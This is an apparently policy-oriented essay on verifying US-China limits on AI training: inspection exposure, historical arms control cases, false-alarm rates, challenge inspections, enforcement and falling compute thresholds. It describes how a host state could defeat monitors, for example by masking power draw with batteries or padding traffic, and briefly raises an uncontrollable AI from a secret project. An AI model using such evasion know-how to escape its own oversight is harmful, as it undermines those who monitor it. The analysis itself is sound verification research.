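If λ is 10 percent and τ is 50 percent, cheating is discovered 55 percent of the time. This assumes that successful cheating becomes known, which may not be true of secret AI development, because a state could train a powerful model and use it quietly for cyberattacks. The chance of discovery would then be at most 50 percent, and inspectors would need better monitoring to make up the difference.

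In this model, the upper limit on monitoring depends on how tempted the inspecting side is to misuse what it learns. Above a certain level of monitoring, the inspecting side would rather exploit the information in a war or an arms race than keep the agreement. The host foresees this and refuses to allow that much monitoring.

The model also implies that if monitoring revealed nothing useful beyond compliance, the two sides could always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat and even with imperfect monitoring. This is probably the best theoretical argument for investing in privacy-preserving audits. The model leaves out false alarms. Coe and Vaynman say that a modest number would not change the main results, but that a high rate would make an agreement harder to sustain.

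By 1996, Iraq had suspended its programs to build weapons of mass destruction, but it continued to obstruct inspections of presidential palaces and the Special Security Office. This office was responsible for both hiding the weapons programs and protecting Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to overthrow. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the resulting uncertainty contributed to the 2003 invasion. Similarly, a government that kept inspectors out of an AI cluster might be hiding a forbidden training run or protecting intelligence work on the same chips.

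A state may also want to hide weakness. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections partly because they would reveal how low its military stocks had fallen and make its promise to defend France less believable. The great powers did limit large warships, which spies could easily see under construction.

Inspections became acceptable in the 1980s when negotiators narrowed their scope. In the first round of talks on intermediate-range missiles, the United States proposed inspections of any missile-related site at any time, then decided it could not accept the same access to its own sites. In the second round, it proposed intrusive monitoring of only one production facility, with a sensor to identify banned missiles without revealing technical details of permitted ones. Soviet leaders, meanwhile, concluded that inspections would embarrass their military more than endanger it.

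These cases fit the theory well, but they don't show how often exposure alone prevented an agreement. The arms races in the three settings that Coe and Vaynman studied account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries, but other disputes between the same rivals surely contributed to that spending.

### Where AI data centers fall

Some technologies make the dilemma worse. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, rate weapons technologies on two scales. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military use from civilian use. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. When military and civilian uses look alike, inspectors have to look more closely, and when the technology is widely used, a close look is more likely to expose other secrets.

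They applied these scales to 24 technologies in 29 historical cases. Some technologies appear more than once because they changed over time.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | Best prospects (2 cases), such as long-range missiles after 1970 | Agreements with little or restricted inspection (16 cases), such as warships and aircraft |
| Hard to distinguish | Agreements possible with close inspection (6 cases), such as nuclear fuel production | "Dead zone" (5 cases), such as drones, cyber weapons and anti-satellite weapons |

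The only agreement in the dead zone was the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems. Talks on anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and the Soviet Union wanted the ban to cover the US Space Shuttle. The United States did not want Soviet inspectors examining equipment that so much of its military and economy relied on.

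Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone as well, because military AI will probably look like civilian AI except in its code, and states will be reluctant to show code that could reveal how other systems work. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (2026) contrasts AI models with Soviet missiles. The banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25 shared an identical first stage, but inspectors could tell them apart by their neutron radiation. No comparable external measurement shows whether a model will obey an order or escalate a conflict.

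This objection is strong against a treaty on military uses of AI but weaker against a limit on training. To enforce a training limit, inspectors need to recognize large runs, whoever they are for, and these leave physical traces in power use, cooling and network traffic. Vaynman and Volpe also left microprocessors and other components out of their data, so their forecast for AI extends the theory beyond the cases they tested.

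A large AI data center is fairly easy to identify from the building, but it is much harder to tell whether the work inside is civilian or military, because the same chips can do both. Civilian and military uses are also highly integrated for this reason, although there are still few of the largest clusters. An agreement to announce large training runs would therefore fall near the edge of the dead zone, while rules on how armies use their models would fall deep inside it.

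Governments can also reduce what they must reveal to inspectors by changing how they deploy a technology. In the 1960s, missiles and space rockets used similar launch pads, so American negotiators wanted to inspect both. Once the Soviet Union began putting missiles in hardened silos, American intelligence could easily tell them from space rockets, and the United States stopped asking for inspections in the talks of the 1970s. Building AI sites apart from other sensitive work would likewise reduce what inspections give away.

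If a technology stays in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating behavior, such as an attack with a forbidden system, instead of the technology's development. This requires much less access, but other states can respond only after the damage has happened.

### What each inspection reveals

The table lists what a rival could learn from each means of inspection. The second column covers the case where every safeguard works, and the third covers the case where one fails.

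| Means of inspection | What a rival learns anyway | What a failed safeguard could reveal | Who has most to lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register and location checks | Total capacity; locations of the chips in the sample | Location of every chip | Governments |
| Site visits | Layout, cooling, cabling and spare power supply | Code or documents; good places to hide a listening device | Governments and companies |
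| Power meter on the site | Idle capacity; when large jobs start and stop | More detail about the workload | Governments and companies |
| Probes on chips | What kind of work the chips are doing | Model structure, perhaps weights | Companies |
| Network taps | How much data leaves, unless the host pads the traffic | Users' conversations; weights | Users and companies |
| Logs for compute accounting | Size and timing of runs; unused capacity | Customers' names; failed experiments | Governments, companies and users |
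| Re-running samples | When each part of a run finished; whether it matches the record | Code, data, weights and training methods | Companies |
| Tests of a model | That the model exists; its score | Weights; the inspecting side's secret questions | Companies and the inspecting side |
| Interviews and whistleblowing | What staff choose to say | Training methods; people whom spies might recruit | Companies and staff |

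Governments mainly fear losing a future conflict. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that data centers may increasingly become targets for adversaries who want to harm a rival. Satellites can already see a 100-megawatt site, so confirming its location would do little extra harm. It would be worse to reveal which transformer the whole site depends on, or how much unused capacity the military could take over in a crisis.

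Companies have more to fear from competitors. A competitor that steals a model's weights can run the model immediately, and one that learns a better training method can use it for every later model. Companies may also worry that their government will accept the loss of their trade secrets in return for a diplomatic success. Chemical companies pressed for limits on inspections for this reason during negotiations on the Chemical Weapons Convention.

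A network tap would handle users' private messages, legal questions and business plans, but users would take no part in the negotiations. They may fear their own government as much as a foreign one, because records kept for a treaty could also help domestic police. Baker and colleagues therefore want to limit verification to jobs that use thousands of chips for months, which would exclude most individual activity.

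Proposals for privacy-preserving audits define confidentiality mainly as protecting models, data and code from theft. Enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs are designed to do this, but they do much less to hide the number of chips, the power supply or the date of a test. A technically excellent audit could therefore reassure companies but leave military leaders nearly as worried as before.

Exposure can also benefit the inspected state. In 1967, West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use nuclear inspectors for industrial espionage, but they recognized that inspections would show Moscow that West Germany was not secretly building a bomb. A state with no hidden training run would similarly want its rival to know that.

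### How harmless reports add up

Daley's condition of filterability builds on Vaynman's idea of demonstrable control over collected information. It requires that a host be able to verify what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. In War on the Rocks, he adds that the system itself must separate evidence of compliance from everything else, because a promise to ignore the rest isn't enough.

A host can check fairly well what inspectors collect, for example by copying every message that leaves a monitoring device, but checking what they keep is much harder. Once a file reaches a rival government's computer, no deletion certificate can prove that nobody made a copy, and the host can't track the file between ministries. Filterability is therefore much more plausible if the sensitive data never leaves the site.

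Even properly filtered reports can reveal a lot when a rival combines them. Suppose a laboratory with 10,000 H100s reports every week only the share of its chips working on large jobs. The share stays near zero for two months, rises to 80 percent for 12 weeks and then falls back. A rival could infer a training run on about 8,000 chips, which would total about 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP if the chips ran at 40 percent of peak speed. If the laboratory released its last two models 16 weeks after similar peaks, the rival could also guess when the next one is due.

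Replacing the percentage with a yes or no would hide the size of the run, but the rival would still know its start and end dates to within a week. Daley notes that a rival could combine such reports with satellite images, job advertisements, research papers and chip deliveries. Reports of broken or unavailable chips could also show how reliable a country's computing infrastructure is.

Stored data may become more revealing over time. Better software might find patterns in old power readings that nobody can detect today. New outside information, such as a leaked document that dates one experiment, may also let a rival interpret years of logs. A host therefore has to consider how a rival might analyze its data in ten years, without knowing what tools the rival will have.

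Some secrets also lose value with age. A training schedule from 2026 would be little use in 2031, but floor plans and users' conversations could still do harm. Recordings of the electrical current in individual chips might be the hardest to judge, because someone could later find a way to recover model weights from them, and the damage would then depend on whether the model still mattered.

Daley claims more generally that better AI analysis improves both detection and collateral inference. In the illustrative example, one privacy method produced an acceptable range of 60 to 100 percent. If better analysis raised detection by a quarter and doubled exposure, that range would shrink to between 48 and 50 percent. Improving the inspectors' software could thus eliminate nearly all of the room for agreement. If the parties responded by reducing access, politicians who opposed the agreement could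 cite the remaining uncertainty to demand more inspections.

### What it costs to reveal less

The simplest remedy is to report less detail. If a site rounded its power use to the nearest 10 megawatts, a rival would learn less about its daily work. But a declared load of 10 megawatts could then conceal almost 5 more, enough for nearly 5,000 H100s. At 40 percent of peak speed, those chips could perform about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days. Reporting less often could also hide violations, because a whole training run could fit between two quarterly reports.

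Giving inspectors detailed logs after a delay protects the inspected state's research schedule without removing detail from the data. After six months, the logs would have lost most of their commercial value. A 90-day training run would also be over by then, so inspectors could use the logs to support a penalty but not to stop the violation. Delay would also defeat the purpose of an agreement meant to give early warning. The parties could combine delayed logs with immediate alarms if they trusted the device that raised them.

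Deleting inspection data limits what a future rival can extract from it, but it also prevents inspectors from reopening a case. If a defector described a secret run three years later, the readings that could confirm the story would be gone. The host could instead keep the raw data on site in a jointly locked store, while inspectors held only hashes. Inspectors would know if the host destroyed the data, but they could not recover what it had shown.

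Host review lets a government read every message before it leaves the country. The host could catch an accidental leak, but it could also block an alarm or learn what the inspectors suspect. A fixed message format and a short deadline would limit this abuse, and the system should record every blocked message. Baker and colleagues point out that an agreement could treat refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself. That would discourage blocking, although the Iraqi case suggests that a refusal does not always hide the forbidden activity.

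The INF Treaty also limited exposure by ending inspections after a set period and relying on national intelligence from then on. This worked partly because both countries had destroyed the banned missiles. AI chips would remain in use, so their owners could start a forbidden run as soon as inspections ended.

For most purposes, the best compromise is probably to keep detailed data in the jointly locked store and send out only brief alarms that the host can read but not alter. The inspecting side would lose some independence, since it would need the host's cooperation to recheck the data. That seems a smaller loss than rounding the data so much that inspectors could miss a violation.

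A neutral agency could receive the data instead of a rival. Coe and Vaynman think this would remove the dilemma in principle, but both sides would have to trust the agency to report cheating and keep spies out. Keeping spies out is hard to promise after Iraq's experience with inspectors.

Equal exposure, in which each side reveals the same categories of information, might harm one side more than the other, although it sounds fair and is easy to explain to a parliament. American planning permits, company filings and newspapers already describe many data centers, so China would probably learn less from a public list of both countries' sites than the United States would. The Cold War had a similar imbalance. The United States believed that its openness put it at a disadvantage, so it favored cooperative monitoring, which the more closed Soviet Union resisted. If both sides revealed their training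 methods, the one with the better methods would lose more. To make the harm equal, the two sides would have to agree on what each secret is worth, which neither could do without describing the secrets.

### Distrust in September 2026

Washington and Beijing would trust each other very little with AI secrets at the start. On 8 September 2026, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused Chinese developers of having copied abilities from American models since at least late 2024. AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) reports that the agencies named DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, and said the Chinese government was likely aware. AFP's *Washington accuses Chinese AI firms of 'systematic' theft from US rivals* (2026) also lists MiniMax and StepFun.

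Distillation means training one model on another model's answers. Developers don't need the original model's code or weights, and many use the method legitimately (Financial Express, *What is AI distillation*). The dispute is over large-scale unauthorized use. The White House had made a similar accusation in April, alleging that foreign groups, mainly based in China, used tens of thousands of surrogate accounts to avoid detection (Eadicicco, 2026, *White House accuses China of copying American AI models in 'industrial-scale' campaign*).

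China's commerce ministry called the September US claims about AI distillation groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The ministry accused Washington of seeking a monopoly over computing power and threatened countermeasures if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese companies.

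The accusations show what each government would suspect the other's inspectors of doing, though they don't prove what the companies did. American officials would expect anything a Chinese inspector learned to reach DeepSeek or Alibaba, and Chinese officials would expect American inspectors to look for evidence to support new sanctions.

The dispute also shows that a model's answers are valuable. An audit should therefore release scores and keep the answers sealed, especially if the model isn't public. If the model is already on sale, a private audit would add little to the exposure that sales already create. AFP reports that the Chinese laboratories allegedly used millions of exchanges with American models, while a test score contains only a few bits of information.

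The dialogue and incident channel that the two governments agreed on later that month require much less trust than inspections would. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) classes them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps to reduce secrecy and the risk of accidental escalation.

### Why leaders and followers value secrets differently

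A leading state has more to lose than a trailing one if inspectors discover how it trains its models, because its rival can use the information to catch up. The trailing state also gains more from early warning of the leader's next large training run, so it might welcome monitoring that the leader would refuse, as Daley points out.

The trailing state also has secrets to protect and, like Britain between the wars, may not want anyone to see how weak it is. If inspectors confirmed that Chinese developers were desperately short of chips, Washington would have evidence that its export controls were working and a reason to tighten them. It would also have a reason to tighten them if inspectors found large stocks of smuggled chips.

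Unequal stakes could prevent an agreement even with a good privacy method. In the illustrative example, suppose the method halves exposure and inspectors still need to check more than 60 percent of the work. The trailing state would accept almost complete inspection if the agreement were worth 40 units to it, but the leader would accept less than 50 percent if the agreement were worth only 20. The trailing state could raise the leader's limit to 75 percent by offering a concession worth 10 units, perhaps in trade.

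The leader might accept inspection without such compensation if it doubted that its lead would last. But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told an audience in Dallas on the day of the distillation accusations that China could "never get ahead" of the United States in AI, according to AP. A government that believed this would see little benefit in letting China inspect its data centers.

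## From an alarm to a finding of violation

Suppose that an inspectorate monitors 500 data centers and runs one automatic test on each every month, such as checking the power meter for the rhythm of a large training run. That makes 6,000 tests a year. If 1 percent of tests on honest sites raise an alarm anyway, inspectors will get about 60 false alarms a year. Suppose also that one site breaks the agreement during one of those months, and that the test has a 90 percent chance of catching it. Then:

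share of alarms that are genuine = 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 60) = 1.5%

More than 98 percent of the alarms from this fairly accurate test would be false, so no government should accuse a rival on the basis of an alarm alone.

### Combining tests

A second test of the same quality would help a great deal if its errors were independent of the first test's. Both tests would wrongly flag the same site in the same month once in 10,000 tries, or 0.6 times a year. An alarm from both would be genuine about 57 percent of the time. However, both would catch the real violation only 81 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9).

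Inspectors could also use other rules for opening a case:

| Rule for opening a case | False alarms a year | Chance of catching the violation | Share of alarms that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 60 | 90% | 1.5% |
| Either of two tests | 119 | 99% | 0.8% |
| Both of two tests | 0.6 | 81% | 57% |
| At least two of three tests | 1.8 | 97% | 35% |

The two-of-three rule looks like the best compromise, though every site would need a third kind of instrument. These shares also depend on how often states cheat. If a violation happened only once in ten years, an alarm raised by two tests together would be genuine just 12 percent of the time. Such an alarm would justify asking questions or sending a team, but not declaring a violation.

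### When one operator controls both signals

At a data center, two tests can easily fail together because the same operator can flatten the power draw with batteries, pad the network traffic, and write the job log that inspectors use to interpret both. If there is a 20 percent chance that a state has found a disguise that defeats both tests, the chance that both catch a violation in a given month falls from 81 to 65 percent. Repeating the tests every month can't raise the chance that both ever catch it above 80 percent, because the same disguise works each time.

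A single innocent cause, such as a large batch of documents, might set off both the power meter and the chip sensors. If one in ten false alarms on the first test comes with a false alarm on the second, inspectors will get six double false alarms a year instead of 0.6, and the share of double alarms that are genuine will drop from 57 to 12 percent.

The parties would do better to combine evidence from sources that no single operator can influence, such as a power meter at the site, a chip supplier's records abroad and an employee's testimony. Koopmanschap and Barten similarly note that combining methods improves the search for hidden sites when the methods are independent. Before relying on that independence, the parties could test it in a joint exercise where a host tries to defeat two instruments at once.

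### Following one case

The proposals cover different parts of the process from alarm to penalty. The hypothetical case below combines them, and its times are illustrative. A site in Guizhou has 10,000 chips, declared to be used only for answering users' requests. Its power meter records a steady rhythm in electricity use, and a network tap shows more traffic between the chips than the declared work needs.

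| Step | What happens | Who could delay or block it | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly | Two instruments raise alarms repeatedly | The operator, by interfering with them | 3 |
| Request for explanation | Inspectors ask for the job logs | The host, by answering slowly | 7 |
| Managed access | Inspectors re-run some of the work and trace cables | The host, by disputing what they may see | 7 |
| Challenge inspection | Inspectors search the site and nearby buildings at short notice | The host, or a member with a veto | 8 |
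| Technical report | Inspectors set out what they found and could not explain | Inspectors from the accused state | 10 |
| Political decision | Governments decide whether a violation occurred | Either founding power, if it has a veto | 14 |
| Response | Governments impose the agreed consequences | The same | Varies |

Most cases should end with the request for an explanation. The operator might point to a declared batch job, and inspectors could check the logs against the fingerprints the operator submitted earlier. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, War on the Rocks, 2026) proposes that the parties agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and what follows from one. If they waited until after an alarm, each government would have a reason to choose the definition that suited it.

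When a re-run fails, somebody has to decide how serious the mismatch is. *If you can't trust then verify*, a blog post based on Cankaya's work on network taps, suggests giving the data to a computer that a neutral third party maintains inside the sealed audit room. Alternatively, the treaty could require a team of people to examine the data. A computer would be faster and keep the host's secrets inside the room, but both rivals would have to trust whoever programmed it. It might also misjudge a kind of mismatch that its programmers had not foreseen.

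If the suspicion extends to undeclared buildings, inspectors need a right to search them. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, suggests international search warrants for properties, files and computers. An international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve them. The accusing government could show the judge its intelligence in private. The parties should appoint the judges when the agreement starts, because a state under suspicion could otherwise delay the search by rejecting every candidate.

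Each step is another test for a violation. If the site visit were as accurate as the two instruments and independent of them, finding a problem there would raise the chance of a real violation from 57 to 99 percent. The technical report should explain how likely an honest site is to produce the same evidence. Governments would then decide whether the remaining doubt was small enough for them to act.

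### Automatic triggers and accusations

Six of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include challenge inspections, even though no member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever requested one. Governments fear retaliation and exposing their sources, and they hesitate to accuse a state that a great power protects. In an AI agreement, the most important suspects would be great powers themselves. A false accusation would also make the next one less believable. A government that accused its rival after every double alarm would be wrong 43 percent of the time, even if the tests were independent.

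With the automatic triggers that Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose, governments would not have to make accusations about declared sites, but the false-alarm rate would have to be low. Sixty unnecessary inspections a year would be expensive and give opponents of the treaty plenty to complain about, while two might be tolerable.

A state that knew which reading would trigger an inspection could also try to stay just below it. Automatic triggers work only where there are instruments, so they would miss a secret cluster in a warehouse. Suspicions about such a cluster are more likely to come from an informant or an intelligence agency, and no simple formula can weigh that kind of evidence. An agreement would still need a way for states to request inspections, preferably through a judge.

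### What would happen to a violator

Technical proposals often stop at detection. Koopmanschap and Barten, for example, leave aside what should happen next and what response would deter a violator. They do discuss one way to limit the damage while governments argued. If a state kept its chips in monitored buildings, the operator could cut the power to a whole building from one point, and inspectors could keep checking that it was off. This would work only if the state cooperated. Four of the eight proposals they compared also include kill switches, but few governments would want a rival to be able to turn off their data centers.

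Scher and colleagues would offer states benefits for joining the MIRI draft agreement, such as security and access to AI infrastructure. The coalition could suspend these benefits after a violation. Enforcement would start with diplomacy, economic sanctions and visa bans. If those failed, countries could use other means to disrupt or slow the forbidden project. They compare such disruption with past interventions against violations of arms control agreements, which suggests that they would not rule out force.

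According to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), American and Israeli efforts to destroy Iran's nuclear facilities and pressure Iran into negotiating away its program have not succeeded so far. Attacking a data center might achieve even less, because the model would survive if anyone had copied its weights elsewhere. Attacking one in China or the United States would also risk a nuclear war.

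If one of the two founding powers were the violator, it could veto any collective penalty against itself. The parties could prevent this by making penalties take effect automatically unless members voted to stop them, and by denying the accused a vote. But on a two-member council, the accuser would then decide the case alone. An independent panel would be fairer, though neither government has shown any willingness to accept such a panel's judgment on its own security.

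The other founding power could still act alone. Washington already restricts chip sales to China, so it has fewer trade penalties left to threaten. Either government's most credible threat would be to leave the agreement and resume its own development. But if the agreement was meant to prevent a dangerous race, carrying out that threat would restart the race. The threat would deter cheating mainly if the cheating government expected to gain little before the other side caught up.

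### Detecting a violation in time

The IAEA aims for timely detection when a country diverts nuclear material, as Panda and McKeon note. For AI, the equivalent condition would be:

time to detect + time to decide + time to respond < time the violator needs to gain a lasting advantage

The Guizhou case takes 49 days from the first reading to a political decision. If the first reading came 20 days into a 90-day run, governments would decide on day 69, with more than three-quarters of the run complete. With three times as many chips, the run would take about 30 days and finish while inspectors were still seeking access.

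Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If that were still true, a government that kept an agreement while its rival broke it might lose its lead before the dispute was over.

The agreement could therefore require a host to pause the suspected job and seal its saved weights as soon as it failed to explain an anomaly. In the Guizhou case, the pause would begin on day 10 of the investigation instead of day 49. Operators might accept a few unnecessary pauses a year, but probably not dozens. Sealing the weights would also come too late if the host had already sent a copy elsewhere.

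### Why limits on compute would have to fall

A limit on compute weakens as developers learn to get the same ability from less of it. Suppose the compute needed for a dangerous ability halves every year. A model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train today would take about 3 × 10²³ in five years. Training it in 90 days at 40 percent of peak speed would require about 3,200 H100s now but only about 100 then, few enough to fit in a shipping container. Daley warns in War on the Rocks that a run could comply with the old limit and still produce a much more capable model than the negotiators expected.

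The parties would have to lower the limit and inspect smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide that use more than 10 megawatts. Between 10,000 and 30,000 use more than 0.1 megawatts, roughly what 100 H100s need. If inspectors tested 20,000 sites every month with the original test, they would get 2,400 false alarms a year. Requiring a second independent test would reduce that to 24, but with one real violation a year, only 3 percent of double alarms would be genuine. Those estimates count only recognized data centers. A hidden 0.1-megawatt site would use about as much power as a mid-size business, and there are millions of such businesses.

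Limits on further training of existing models are even harder to enforce. The MIRI draft sets that limit at 10²³ FLOP, which 32 H100s could reach in 90 days. Monitoring declared chips should still work as limits fall, because inspectors monitor each chip individually. But enforcement will cost more as more people become able to break the rules.

### Restricting research

Governments could slow the fall in these limits by restricting research into better algorithms, as the MIRI draft proposes. In a separate paper, Scher lists 28 mechanisms that could help verify such restrictions, without deciding which research to forbid. But much of this research needs very little compute. Scher cites a study which found that around half of the algorithmic innovations used in two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took fewer than eight H100-equivalents, or about one server, to develop. Scher knows of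 no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

Inspectors would have a better chance of detecting secret algorithm research when researchers tried to apply an idea at scale. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers need more chips to find out which are useful. Inspectors could review the training code used on monitored clusters and look for unfamiliar methods. A secret team could still discover a better algorithm on a single server but would have trouble using it on the largest clusters without being detected.

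To find secret projects, Scher would rely mainly on whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. Investigators could also interview researchers or run stings, offering them work on a fake secret project. Scher includes polygraphs as an additional screening tool but acknowledges that scientists have not shown them to be reliable.

Known AI laboratories would face closer supervision. AI systems could scan the laboratories' code for forbidden research and report only the relevant findings. Full-time auditors could work inside the laboratories, much as regulators have stationed inspectors at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. Researchers might have to register their plans, submit results for review before publication, and work in secure rooms without personal devices. On monitored chips, software could examine every question users put to a model and every answer it gives.

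People would lose considerable scientific freedom and privacy. It is hard to predict where research will lead, so reviewers would probably delay or block some harmless work. Software that examined every conversation with a model would read the private messages of people who had nothing to do with AI research. Scher warns that without adequate safeguards, governments could use these powers for political repression or surveillance.

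False alarms would also affect individuals. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI. If investigators screened 20,000 of them a year and wrongly flagged 1 percent, 200 innocent people would come under suspicion. In some countries, that could put them in danger.

Scher informally estimates that criminal penalties would cut effort on frontier AI research to between 1 and 10 percent of its previous level, but calls the figure speculative. Verification would become much harder if AI systems could do the research themselves, because a secret project might then need little more than chips.

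Research restrictions are the least attractive part of the MIRI plan, but its limits on compute would probably not last long without them. Whistleblower programs are the obvious place to start, because they intrude very little on other people and require no new technology.

### How much certainty is enough

Panda and McKeon advise AI verification specialists not to design for the worst case. An AI agreement designed to rule out every possible violation would need access to military clusters, universities and perhaps private homes, and it is hard to imagine either government signing it. Panda and McKeon understand the temptation, because governments find extreme scenarios harder to ignore when the possible consequences are grave. American planners, for example, never stopped worrying about a Soviet first strike.

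Scher and colleagues argued for a stricter standard in their 2025 draft, before Panda and McKeon gave this advice. They argue that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction is unacceptable, and that governments routinely take strict precautions against much less likely and less serious risks. If one secret project could create an AI system that nobody could control, a single missed violation might be catastrophic, and an 81 percent chance of detection would be alarmingly low.

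This is a strong argument for reducing the risk, but it does not show that governments should reject imperfect verification. Suppose an unrestricted race carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, and an agreement with some gaps cuts this to 2 percent. Two percent is still frightening, but the risk would stay at 10 percent while governments waited for perfect verification.

Imperfect verification could leave an honest state worse off if it gave up its own program while its rival cheated. How certain verification must be therefore depends on what each state gives up. A government loses little if it has promised only to announce its large training runs and its rival hides one. If it has halted its most advanced work, it risks far more and can reasonably demand more intrusive inspections.

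*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* supports starting with an incomplete verification system, provided the parties can quickly close its gaps later. They might begin with automatic tests at the largest declared sites. The original agreement should set the conditions for extending the tests to smaller sites, because a state that had already started to cheat would have a strong reason to oppose those conditions later.
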